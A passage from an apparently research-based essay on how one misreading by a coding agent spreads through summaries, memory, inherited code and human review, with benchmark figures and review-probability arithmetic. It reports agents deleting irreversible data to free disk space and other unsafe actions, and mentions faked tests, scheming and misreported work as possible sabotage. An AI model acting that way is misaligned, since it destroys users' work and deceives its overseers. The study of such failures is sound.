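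How often the doubt disappears depends heavily on the kind of note, and also on the source of the claim. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) examined 60 summaries and 250 short memory notes based on claims marked as unverified, such as a claim that somebody had authorised a password reset. Between 10% and 13% of the summaries presented the claim as fact. For the memory notes, which are much more compressed, the figure ranged from 36% to 90% across five compressors. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites a study by Kwon in which 55% of the notes made from conversational hearsay no longer showed how well established the claim was, compared with 7% of those made from business email. The paper suggests that compressors drop words like "reportedly" because they treat them as phrasing, and keep what looks like content. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents then respond to the confident wording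 regardless of where the claim came from.

In Pi, the open-source harness that Woolford and Suzuki used, the model that writes the summary does not see the agent's earlier reasoning, so a doubt that the agent expressed only in its reasoning cannot reach the summary.

An unsupported line in a summary can cause a wrong action. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, studied an agent that carried out tasks in simulated apps and received a new summary whenever its context filled up. In 29 of the 35 failed runs they traced, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. Only four of those 29 entries were supported by anything the agent had observed. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary changed this to an instruction to send the list of films, so the agent sent every title in the note, including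 those the friend had not asked for.

Such entries seldom last, however. Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the next summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. Min and Chen found that the summariser mostly invented new ones each time, about four per summary. In a batch, dropping the line about timeouts might not help for long, because the recent edits still in the context all leave bare numbers unchanged, and the summariser could infer the same rule from them next time. Min and Chen also count the previous summary as a valid source, so the line about milliseconds is unsupported when it first appears but supported once it has survived a compaction.

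Compaction can also erase a decision. When Woolford and Suzuki restarted their session with Pi's default summary in place of the conversation, the agent kept to its plan in only 13 of 35 runs. Their own method, which keeps everything the agent wrote to the user word for word, raised this to 24 of 35. Losing a wrong decision would help, since the agent would have to think again when it reached the next bare number.

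But the summaries in this experiment also introduced an error. The agent had concluded that it could intercept the copy function, yet 26 of the 35 summaries said flatly that this was impossible. Several agents then treated the claim as their own finding, and one wrote "Confirmed" after it. Several others went back to the code and overturned it. The strength of the claim had no clear link to the outcome here. The result was much worse with GPT-6.1 Terra, a hosted model. Every summary described the investigation as finished, 16 of 20 said there was no supported way to do it, and none of the 20 runs kept to the plan. A wrong decision may therefore enter a long run at a compaction, well after the agent first encountered the case.

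*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied chains of agents that left notes for one another. The agents wrote down their conclusions but left out observations they hadn't recognised as important. Most of this loss occurred because each agent based its note on the previous one. In the timeout example, an agent might have noticed that one call with a timeout of 30, with no unit given, sometimes took two seconds to return. If the agent didn't see why this mattered, it would leave the observation out of its note, and the next agent couldn't use it to question the unit.

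Some agents also keep a memory from one task to the next. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in the memory of an agent that answered questions about long conversations with images. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the wrong values were still there, and the agent quoted the altered record in 97% of its wrong answers. The planted values raised the failure rate by 68 points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records supported the right answer. For the timeouts, the comment that gives the unit is such evidence, but it helps only if the agent opens the file. An earlier study, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), similarly found that an agent that planned routes for a car did worse when it stored its own imperfect plans as examples than when its stored examples contained no errors.

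Deleting a wrong note may not stop the error from coming back. If a maintainer deletes the note about milliseconds, the stored records of earlier runs still contain the edits that followed it, so an agent that extracts lessons from those records may write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this loop error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Their evidence is that later rules resembled earlier ones, which is consistent with the loop but does not prove it. They also found that keeping both rules and records was sometimes worse than keeping either alone. On simulated household tasks with Llama 4 Scout, the success rate was 41.6% with records, 42.7% with rules and 33.3% with both. But with Gemma 4 on science tasks, keeping both was better than keeping either alone.

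These memory studies are good evidence that doubt disappears and that wrong notes affect later actions, but none of their tasks involved code, and they don't measure how often this happens in a batch of edits. A written rule given to many subagents works like a note that reaches all of them at once.

### Finished code as precedent

Clearing the conversation and deleting the notes still leaves the edits in the files. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates the record of an action from its lasting effect, and notes that studies like that of Sinha and colleagues could not tell the two apart because their models had no environment to change.

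Suppose the maintainer merges the 400 changes, and a month later a new agent has to add five network calls. It has no conversation or notes from the first run, so it opens a nearby file to see how the project writes such calls. If it finds `timeout=30`, it will probably copy that. If it opens one of the files where the unit was clear, it finds `timeout=30000` and gets the new calls right. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over unfinished work, used handover notes with a line for "remaining uncertainty". An agent that receives only the repository gets no such line, so the 30 looks as certain as any other number in the code.

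Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a very similar case in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They asked Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, to work on unidiff, a Python library that reads files listing changes to code. The first task was to add a function that reads such a list from a string. The agent split the string into lines in a way that removed the line-ending characters, and the code failed tests that the agent could not see. In a new session, the researchers asked it to make another part of the library accept strings as well. The agent read its earlier code, reused the same line-splitting and failed again.

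When the second task started from the developers' code instead, the same agent converted the string correctly. But that code already contained the correct conversion, so the agent may have copied what it found in both sessions. The comparison shows how strongly existing code can influence a fresh agent, though each version ran only once and neither tested what the agent would have done without an example to follow.

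The case comes from SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 three-task sequences that Pan and colleagues built from 50 real Python projects. They ran each later task twice, once on the developers' code and once on the code the agent had written in the earlier tasks. Every task began in a new session, so only the repository could carry over from earlier tasks. Across five coding systems and two models, this gave 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own code. If the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%.

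This loss came almost entirely from functionality that was already broken. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own code failed tests from a previous task before the new one began. Only 1.9% of those cases ended with all tests passing, although the agents had not been told to repair old failures and could not see the tests. Agents were also 7.6 points less likely to solve the new task in these cases. Where the inherited code passed all earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, the agents did slightly better on their own code than on the developers' (2.7 points, 95% interval −0.5 to 6.1), which suggests that untidy code was not the main cause of the loss.

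In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this question using a method called CodeThread. They removed the bodies of some functions from a project and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed the existing tests, then had an agent fix a real bug in either the rewritten code or the original human code. Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro.

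Patel and colleagues then examined the bugs that an agent fixed in only one of the two versions. The complexity and length of the earlier code did not predict which version would fail. A better predictor was whether the rewritten functions checked their inputs or handled errors differently from the originals, for example by using a default value where the human code would have raised an error. Such a difference multiplied the odds that the agent fixed the bug only in the human version by 1.83. Together, the measured features explained only a small part of the outcomes.

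Another analysis covered 262 cases in which the agent-written functions behaved differently from the human code and the fix succeeded only on the human code. A model acting as judge found that the second agent left the inherited difference unchanged in 85.9% of these cases. The judge connected the difference to the failing test in only 20.6%, so most of the failures had some other or unknown cause.

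The two studies agree that changed behaviour matters more than untidiness, but they differ on code that passes its earlier tests. Pan and colleagues found no disadvantage in such code, while Patel and colleagues found a disadvantage in agent-written code that had all passed. This is possibly because Patel and colleagues had agents rewrite the functions involved in the next bug, where a small deviation is more likely to matter. The studies also used different models. In both, passing means only that the code does what the tests check. The 40 wrong timeouts pass every test in the project, so code containing them would count as sound.

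### The same misreading in separate runs

An agent may repeat a misreading even if nothing carries it from one attempt to the next. The clearest evidence is the runs Mehta collected on 50 bug reports from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, because nothing passed between a model's five attempts at the same report.

| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that solved the problem | Reports on which all five runs submitted a wrong patch |
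|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

For almost every report, a model either solved the problem in all five runs or in none. If GPT-5 had failed each run independently with the same 56% chance, it would have failed all five on about 3 of the 50 reports (50 × 0.56⁵). It failed all five on 19. Some reports are harder than others, which would produce clusters of failures even without a shared misreading. The similarity between the wrong patches is better evidence of a shared misreading. On a measure of similar meaning, GPT-5's five wrong patches for the same report scored 0.85, compared with 0.53 for patches from unrelated reports. This comparison overstates the effect in the same way as the comparison of shared code elements.

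Different models often failed on the same reports. On seven reports, at least three of the four models each submitted five wrong patches, and on eight, no model found the fix in any run. Mehta calls these interpretation traps because the obvious reading of the report leads away from the real fix. Another 16 reports were traps for only one model, so some misreadings come from the report and others from the model.

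Mehta tried two prompts that might have prevented the misreadings. The first told the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its plan before editing. GPT-5's success rate rose from 44.4% to 46.0%, while Claude's fell from 65.2% to 64.8%. These small changes are unsurprising, because an agent that has misread the report will state the misreading and carry on. The second prompt told GPT-5 to write and run a small failing test first. Its success rate barely changed, at 44.0%, though the number of reports with five wrong patches fell from 19 to 16. The test prompt helped in three projects and hurt in two, where Mehta thinks the extra steps used up effort on hard problems.

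In another experiment, Mehta applied the correct fix before the agent started but still gave it the original bug report. The agent should have noticed that the bug was gone and changed nothing. Instead, the four models submitted edits in 60% to 90% of their runs, and only GPT-5 often stopped without editing, in 40% of its runs. The experiment covered ten reports with five runs each, and any non-empty patch counted as a mistake, apparently even one that only added a test. Still, the results suggest that these agents often followed the request even when the code showed that the bug was already fixed.

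Three of the four models date from 2025, and newer models solve a much larger share of this benchmark, so the rate of 19 in 50 is out of date. Newer models may still fail in the same way on harder problems.

Strict tests could also inflate the number. A project's tests may require a detail missing from the bug report, such as a function name. Five sensible patches would then all fail and resemble one another, just as they would after a shared misreading. In the SWE-Maintain benchmark, 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched interfaces, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some of its tests encode the developers' choices.

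Mehta's figures allow a rough check. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, so the eight reports that no model solved must all be among its 19. Even if unfair tests caused all eight failures, 11 reports remain on which GPT-5 failed five times and another model succeeded at least once. Unfair tests may explain some of these 11 too, because a test that one model passes can still reject a different correct solution. Tests can also be too lenient and count wrong patches as solutions, which would make the true number of misreadings higher.

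### Restarting from a clean repository

An error that recurs in finished code may have carried over from earlier work, or the model may tend to make it anyway. To tell which, one can restart the agent at a later point where the same case comes up and change what it has available. Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed this kind of test for failed runs in general.

Suppose that at change 57 the agent reaches another timeout written only as 30. An experimenter restores the repository to its state before the run, opens a new conversation without notes, and asks the agent to update only that call. Doing this twenty times gives an estimate of how often the model misreads the number without any influence from the earlier work. The experimenter then repeats the test, adding back one of these at a time: the conversation up to change 56, the single line about timeouts from the summary, or the repository with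 the first 56 edits in place.

If the agent misreads the number in 2 of the 20 clean restarts and in 19 of the 20 with the earlier conversation, the error spread through the conversation. If it misreads the number 19 times in each set, the conversation added little, and correcting change 12 may not be enough. The result could also fall in between. If the agent misreads the number in half of the clean restarts and in all of the others, it already tends to make the error, and the conversation makes the error more likely.

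The experiment should also include a version in which change 12 is correct. If the agent then converts the 30 at change 57, a single early correction would protect the rest of the batch.

Each existing study covers part of this design. Mehta did five runs per report, each a clean restart, Woolford and Suzuki varied what remained of the conversation, and Pan and colleagues varied the repository. They studied different decisions with different models, so their results cannot be combined to estimate how much each channel contributes to one error.

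## Why uniform errors pass review

When the agent finishes, someone at the company normally reviews its proposed changes before merging them. On platforms such as GitHub, the changes arrive with a description in a pull request. The reviewer reads a diff, which shows the lines the agent removed and the lines that replaced them. The agent has updated the call in 40 places but left the bare number unchanged in each, and the edits all look alike.

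There is a plausible argument that this likeness helps the error through:

1. Reviewers and checking tools treat inconsistency as a sign of error.
2. A uniform error shows no inconsistency.
3. When many lines follow one pattern, a reader assumes that somebody chose it.
4. The reviewer therefore checks whether the agent applied the choice correctly everywhere, and does not ask whether the choice was right.

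One can test the argument about tools with arithmetic, but the evidence about people comes mostly from surveys and from experiments designed to answer other questions.

### Tools that look for exceptions

Some tools find bugs by reading code without running it. They need the rules the code should follow, but in a large project nobody has written most of those rules down. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001) inferred the rules from the code itself. Their method collects what they call beliefs, the things a programmer must or may have assumed when writing a line.

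Some beliefs can be inferred from code with certainty. One Linux driver checks whether a pointer called `card` is null, meaning that it points to nothing, and then uses the pointer in the branch that handles the null case. The check implies that `card` is null in that branch, but the use implies that it isn't. One of the two must be a mistake, and the tool can report the contradiction without knowing which.

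Other beliefs are only likely. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. If a program holds a certain lock nearly every time it touches a certain variable, the lock is probably there to protect the variable, and the rare access without it is probably a bug. The tool assumes that the rule holds, counts how often the code follows it, and ranks the violations by this score:

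z(n, e) = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of places where the rule could apply, e is the number that follow it, and p₀ is the expected share that follow it, which Engler and colleagues typically set at 0.9. The score measures how many standard errors the observed share lies above the expected one. If 999 places out of 1,000 follow the rule, the score is about 10.4 and the single exception goes near the top of the list. If three out of four follow it, the score is −1. A person reads the list from the top and stops when too many reports are false alarms. The method found hundreds of errors in the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD, and many of the reports led to fixes in the Linux kernel.

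Suppose the agent opens the file containing the comment about seconds just before it reaches the last two bare numbers, and converts those two correctly. The other 38 of the 40 timeouts are still wrong. A checker that tests the rule "a bare timeout keeps its old value" finds n = 40 and e = 38, which gives a score of (0.95 − 0.9) / √(0.09/40), or about 1.05. It reports the two exceptions, which are the correct calls. The opposite rule, that a bare timeout should be multiplied by 1,000, has only two examples and scores about −17.9, so the checker ranks the 38 wrong calls last. A maintainer who trusted the ranking would change the two correct calls to match the others.

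If all 40 are wrong, the first rule's score rises to 2.1, but there are no exceptions left to report. Engler and colleagues write that "perfect fits are relatively uninteresting" for finding bugs.

The ranking relies on the majority being right. "Programmers are usually right", Engler and colleagues write, and that is a fair assumption for Linux, because its conventions grew out of the work of hundreds or thousands of people who weren't coordinating with one another. But the 40 timeouts all came from one reading at change 12. They would score 0.33 instead of 2.1 if counted as a single observation, but the formula doesn't account for observations that depend on one another.

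A careful maintainer who asks why two calls differ from the other 38 may still find the comment, and then the error. The contradiction is evidence that something is wrong, and comparing the calls misleads the maintainer only if they then assume the majority is correct.

A uniform error also shows some inconsistency. The 40 wrong timeouts agree with one another but stand out from the other 360, which have values like 30,000. If all 360 are at least 1,000, the rule "a timeout is at least 1,000" holds in exactly 90% of the 400 calls and scores 0. That is below the two false alarms but far above −17.9, so a patient reader of the list would reach the 40 wrong calls. But somebody first has to think of comparing the sizes of the numbers. Engler and colleagues wrote their rule templates by hand, and the templates cover such things as pointers, locks and paired function calls.

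Monitoring that compares several runs of an agent on the same task can also miss uniform errors, because all the runs may share one misreading, as Mehta found.

### How people review agent-written changes

Uniform errors may also get through because nobody reviews the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Another 22.7% had reviews only from other agents, which is weak protection if agents judge as badly as they did in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, where they were right about finished code 53% of the time. People visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%. The true share is probably higher, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving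 a comment.

Agent authorship may not explain the low figure. Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories and found almost equal human participation, at 30.1% of 9,616 agent pull requests and 30.8% of 5,574 human ones. But about 26% of the human comments on agents' work were commands to an agent, for example to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on people's work. Most of the rest counted as human review, a category that included detailed criticism but also remarks as short as "lgtm" (looks good to me).

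Other measures of review activity are mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human review comments per line declined. Both can be true if people argue longer over the changes they do discuss and the volume of code grows faster than the discussion. But thin review lets every kind of error through, so it is no reason to think that uniform errors get through more easily than scattered ones.

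The evidence on whether reviewers use irregularity as a clue comes mostly from experience. Voss, in an essay on generated code, describes how one human mistake points to the next. If an author has handled an empty list but forgotten a missing value, the reviewer can tell that the author was thinking about lists and not about the database, and looks at the database code next. The 40 timeouts give the reviewer no such clue. Voss also claims that generated code has no thinking behind it to reconstruct. That seems too strong, since the trajectory usually records some reasoning from around change 12, though the reviewer doesn't normally see it.

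The limits of human attention and perception are a more basic reason to expect trouble with a long, repetitive diff. In *What Is Code Review For?*, Glyph cites research suggesting that people can't concentrate on more than about 400 lines of code at a time, and lists repetition blindness among the failures of human perception. A diff of 400 one-line edits has at least 800 lines, counting the old and new versions. But this argument comes from general psychology, and fatigue would also make a reviewer miss scattered errors.

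A regular pattern may also make people think that somebody chose it. In code written by people, that inference is often sound. Engler and colleagues used naming conventions and common idioms, which they called latent specifications, to infer what programmers had intended. Forty calls that all leave a bare number alone look a lot like an idiom.

*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest experiment, in which 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between two candidate patches for each of four real security flaws and explained their choices. All the patches compiled and passed the relevant tests. Apart from correctness, participants favoured patches that made clear how the flaw had been fixed, kept the existing behaviour and looked easy to install. A timeout that stays at 30 appears to keep the existing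 behaviour, even if the number now means something else. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* cites another study, in which agent-generated code contained more redundancy than human code, yet reviewers felt better about approving it. Both results suggest that reviewers approve code more readily when it looks clean, but neither study asked them whether they thought somebody had made a decision.

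Programmers say they are wary of agents' work. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of the respondents, 64.9% initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving them. If a doubt remained, 43.9% would block approval of AI-written work, compared with 19.4% for human work. But 55.2% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves would be sufficient evidence for an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. A reviewer who reasoned through such cases here might ask what happens when a server is slow, and find that the program gives up after 0.03 seconds.

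*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a language model. Participants looked longer at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer for complex code. Yet their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which suggests that they read those passages no more closely. The files contained planted faults, but the study did not score who found them, so it can't tell us whether the extra time helped.

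*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants reviewed a change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. A label naming a human or an AI as the source had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Updating a timeout is a very simple edit, so complexity would not explain why a reviewer approves 40 wrong timeout updates.

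A better explanation may be that the diff leaves out what the reviewer needs. The comment about seconds is in a file that the agent didn't change, so the diff doesn't show it. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven things that reviewers want to know about a change, including the reason for it and whether another solution would be better. Estes and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has only the diff and the agent's description can't readily see what the agent inspected or which alternatives failed. They propose adding a short summary taken from the trajectory that could list, for example, the search results that the agent never opened. If the file with the comment were among those results, the summary would lead the reviewer to it. They have not yet tested the summaries on reviewers.

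Without such help, a reviewer is likely to compare the work with the request. In the eye-tracking experiment, the labels included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it, either as a requirement to check against or as documentation. The request to update the timeouts doesn't include the unit, so a reviewer who checks the 400 changes against it will find nothing wrong.

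This supports the conclusion that reviewers check the execution and miss the decision, but on this evidence uniformity plays only a small part. If the batch had contained just one bare number, the reviewer would still have lacked the comment and approved the call. None of these studies compared uniform errors with scattered ones, so the extra effect of uniformity is still a guess.

### The chance of catching at least one

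A uniform error can be harder to catch than a slip, even if it is no harder to recognise, because a reviewer who misses it once may miss it every time. Suppose a reviewer reads a random 40 of the 400 changes and recognises a wrong change half the time.

Suppose a batch of 400 changes contains 40 unrelated slips, and a reviewer reads 40 changes at random, with a 50% chance of recognising any slip they read. Each change they read then has a 5% chance of being a slip they recognise, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

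If the 40 errors are all the same misreading, suppose that half of reviewers see through it whenever they meet it, and the other half never do. A reviewer who can see through it only has to come across one example, and 40 changes will almost certainly include one. The chance of catching the error is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9⁴⁰), or about 49%. (Both formulas treat the changes as independent draws. Allowing for the fact that nobody reads the same change twice moves the results by about one percentage point at most.)

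Reading more changes barely improves the chance of catching the misreading. Going from 20 changes to 40 raises the chance of catching a slip from 64% to 87%, but raises the chance of catching the misreading only from 44% to 49%. Reading all 400 would bring it to 50%. A second reviewer with different knowledge would help more. If that reviewer also had a 50% chance of recognizing the misreading, independently of the first, the maximum chance of catching it would rise to 75%.

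The gap between 87% and 49% comes entirely from the assumption that a reviewer either notices the misreading or never does. If each new example gave the reviewer a fresh 50% chance of noticing, the misreading would be as easy to catch as the slips. Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between. Someone who passes over the first 30 without a unit may start to question it by the tenth, but rereading the number won't show them which unit it is in. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on planted bugs that broke a convention of the field, such as how to count days in an insurance premium, and detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the convention and the model.

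So far the comparison counts only whether the reviewer notices anything, which makes the systematic error look worse than it is. Catching it once can lead to the repair of all 40 timeouts, while catching a dropped zero repairs only one call. On average, the reviewer in the example reads four slips and recognises two, which leaves 38 wrong changes in the code. With the misreading, the review leaves either none or 40, about 20 on average, so the uniform error is better by this measure.

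The advantage shrinks if the reviewer treats a slip as a reason to distrust the whole batch, which is sensible after finding two bad changes in a sample of 40. If catching any slip leads the reviewer to read the other 360 changes, and they still recognise half of the errors, the average number of errors left falls from 38 to about 22. That is close to the figure for the misreading, but the reviewer has to read far more changes to reach it.

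The results also depend on how easily the reviewer recognises an error. In this table, the reviewer again reads 40 changes and repairs only the calls that a caught error directly exposes, which means one call for a slip and all 40 for the misreading.

| Recognition rate | Chance of catching a slip | Chance of catching the misreading | Slips left on average | Misread timeouts left on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
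| 50% | 87% | 49% | 38 | 20 |
| 10% | 33% | 10% | 39.6 | 36 |
| 5% | 18% | 5% | 39.8 | 38 |

Within each row, the misreading is less likely to be caught but leaves fewer errors behind. But the two kinds of error probably belong in different rows, because the misreading is harder to recognise. A reviewer can spot a dropped zero by comparing the old line with the new one, but would need to know about a comment in another file to see that a bare 30 is wrong. If the reviewer recognises slips half the time and the misreading 5% of the time, they have an 87% chance of catching at least one slip and a 5% chance of catching the misreading, and about 38 errors remain in each case. If they recognise the misreading less than 5% of the time, it leaves more errors than the slips do.

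Uniform errors are therefore harder to detect in the sense that a review is less likely to catch even one, provided that reviewers who miss the first example tend to miss the others. Once a reviewer recognises one example, the rest are easier to find than scattered errors. Whether more errors survive on average depends on how often reviewers recognise an example, and nobody has measured that for errors like the timeouts.

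### Decided, authorised or meant to harm

A person who finds the 40 timeouts may say that the change looks deliberate. This could mean that the agent decided on it, that somebody authorised it, or that the agent meant to do damage, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Forty identical results probably have a common cause, so uniform output is some evidence of a decision, but not necessarily one about units. The agent might have written a script that multiplied every timeout with "seconds" in its name and skipped the rest, without considering what a number with no unit meant. Forty separate subagents could also produce the same code without an overall decision.

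Authorisation has to come from someone entitled to give it, for example through an instruction to leave bare numbers alone, a written convention, or a maintainer's reply to a question. Merging the pull request formally authorises the change, but a reviewer who never noticed there was a choice has not approved the agent's reading of the unit.

The finished code also can't show that the agent meant to do harm. Bodkin and colleagues warn that people who don't read AI output carefully may let through both accidental flaws, such as misunderstood requirements, and misaligned behaviour, such as faked tests or scheming. Either could produce the same 40 lines. An honest misreading repeats whenever the same case comes up, so the repetition is not evidence of sabotage. Stronger evidence would be a trajectory in which the agent opened the file, acknowledged that the timeouts were in seconds, left the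 numbers unchanged, and then reported that they were already in milliseconds.

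## How other multi-step agent failures differ

A long run can fail in many ways that don't involve one repeated decision, and a remedy for one kind of failure may not help with another. The failures differ in what links the errors, what the finished work looks like, and what happens when somebody corrects the first error. With the 40 timeouts, correcting the first error at change 12 prevents the other 39, and correcting it after the run shows a reviewer what to search for.

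### Slips that add up

Independent slips are unrelated errors at separate steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets 100 steps in a row right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 400 in a row about 2% of the time. When every step builds on the one before, a single slip can ruin the result. In a batch of 400 separate calls, the same slip rate leaves about 4 wrong calls, each of which needs its own repair, and the rest are right.

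*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that completed a very long chain of steps despite such slips. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Models that try to write out the whole solution usually succeed with up to five or six disks and fail almost every time with more.

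Meyerson and colleagues split the work so that each call to the model made a single move. The model saw the rules, a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and nothing else from earlier calls. It answered each question several times, until one answer had k more votes than any other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins with this probability:

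pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote is right with probability p = 0.99 and an answer needs a lead of k = 4 votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, so a run of a million steps has a 99% chance of having no errors. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was wrong less than 1% of the time, and needed a lead of only three votes. Their system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

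Voting works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one, as Meyerson and colleagues point out. If a model misreads a bare 30 in 19 attempts out of 20, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of the right reading from 5% to about 0.015%, and requiring a larger lead cuts it further. Voting would also have picked a wrong patch on the reports where Mehta found that all five of GPT-5's patches were wrong. The puzzle largely avoided this problem because the researchers supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to interpret anything. Even so, errors clustered on a few steps, one of which needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced the clustering by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted.

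Voting would help if the model misread bare numbers only one time in ten. If an answer needed a lead of three votes to be accepted, the model would get each call right 99.9% of the time and all 40 calls right about 95% of the time, and a failed batch would usually contain only one wrong call. At the same error rate, an agent that decided once and reused the answer would get all 40 right 90% of the time and all 40 wrong the other 10%.

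These figures assume that every voter starts fresh. If the voters all receive the conversation that contains change 12, they will probably repeat the interpretation behind it. But a fresh voter may not know the unit, because a prompt cut down to a single call probably leaves out the comment that gives it.

### Errors that lead to different errors

In a cascade, one error causes later errors of other kinds. Suppose the agent accidentally renames the network function at change 12. Tests then fail, so it edits them to use the new name, and later it adds a second copy of the function for the files that still call the old one. Correcting the name at change 12 would have prevented both later errors. After the run, each error needs its own repair, and a search for the first would not find the others because they look different.

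Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied cascades in 2,518 runs: 1,851 on terminal tasks, 565 on software engineering tasks and 102 on biology data analyses. Most runs used 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run. They counted a step as a mistake only if it changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any solution. Two annotators agreed fairly well on whether a run contained a mistake (kappa 0.77) and on where the first one was (0.73).

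After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs. In 38.5%, its reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. The overall recovery rate hides a large difference between the two main kinds of task:

| | Software engineering | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Chance that a step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance that a step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
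| Failed runs with no single first mistake | 50% | 43% |

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in recovery to feedback. In software engineering, a failing test or an error message often reveals a mistake that the agent's reasoning missed. Within each kind of task, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as agents that didn't. The agent with the timeouts gets no failing test, so its chances of recovering are probably closer to those in the terminal tasks, even though it is editing code.

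In software engineering, a step was 13.7 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one, and in the terminal tasks it was 10.9 times as likely. These ratios don't show on their own that one error causes the next, because some runs are harder than others. Suppose that 95% of runs go wrong on 2% of their steps, that the other 5% go wrong on 60%, and that steps within a run don't affect one another. A step is then wrong 37.5% of the time after a wrong step and 3.2% of the time after a correct one, a ratio of nearly 12 even though no error causes another.

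Rahman and colleagues provide better evidence. They had a model classify 6,967 mistakes as either new or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only about a third of them were new. More than two-thirds of reasoning mistakes were new, though these made up only 11% of the total. The most visible errors in a cascade are therefore often consequences of an earlier one. A second model agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new (kappa 0.64). Sinha and colleagues provide stronger evidence that errors cause errors, from controlled experiments that planted wrong answers in a model's history, though on a much simpler task.

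Some agent failures cause permanent damage. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. Across all the runs, an audit found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible.

About 43% of the failed runs had no single first mistake to mark. Rahman and colleagues think these failures built up gradually from several weak decisions, but some may have resulted from one decision that looked reasonable at the time. An annotator who judged the timeouts by the evidence the agent had at change 12 might accept the agent's reading of the bare 30, then accept the other 39 readings for the same reason. The run would then count as a failure with no single first mistake, even though one decision explains the whole failure.

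The study's list of 88 kinds of mistake includes one very close to the timeouts, in which an agent guesses a wrong default instead of asking about an ambiguous instruction. The model did not give any of the 6,967 mistakes this label. Like the rarity of open cases in other studies, its absence probably reflects the benchmarks more than the agents. The two models also agreed poorly on such fine distinctions (kappa 0.30).

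### Finding the first mistake

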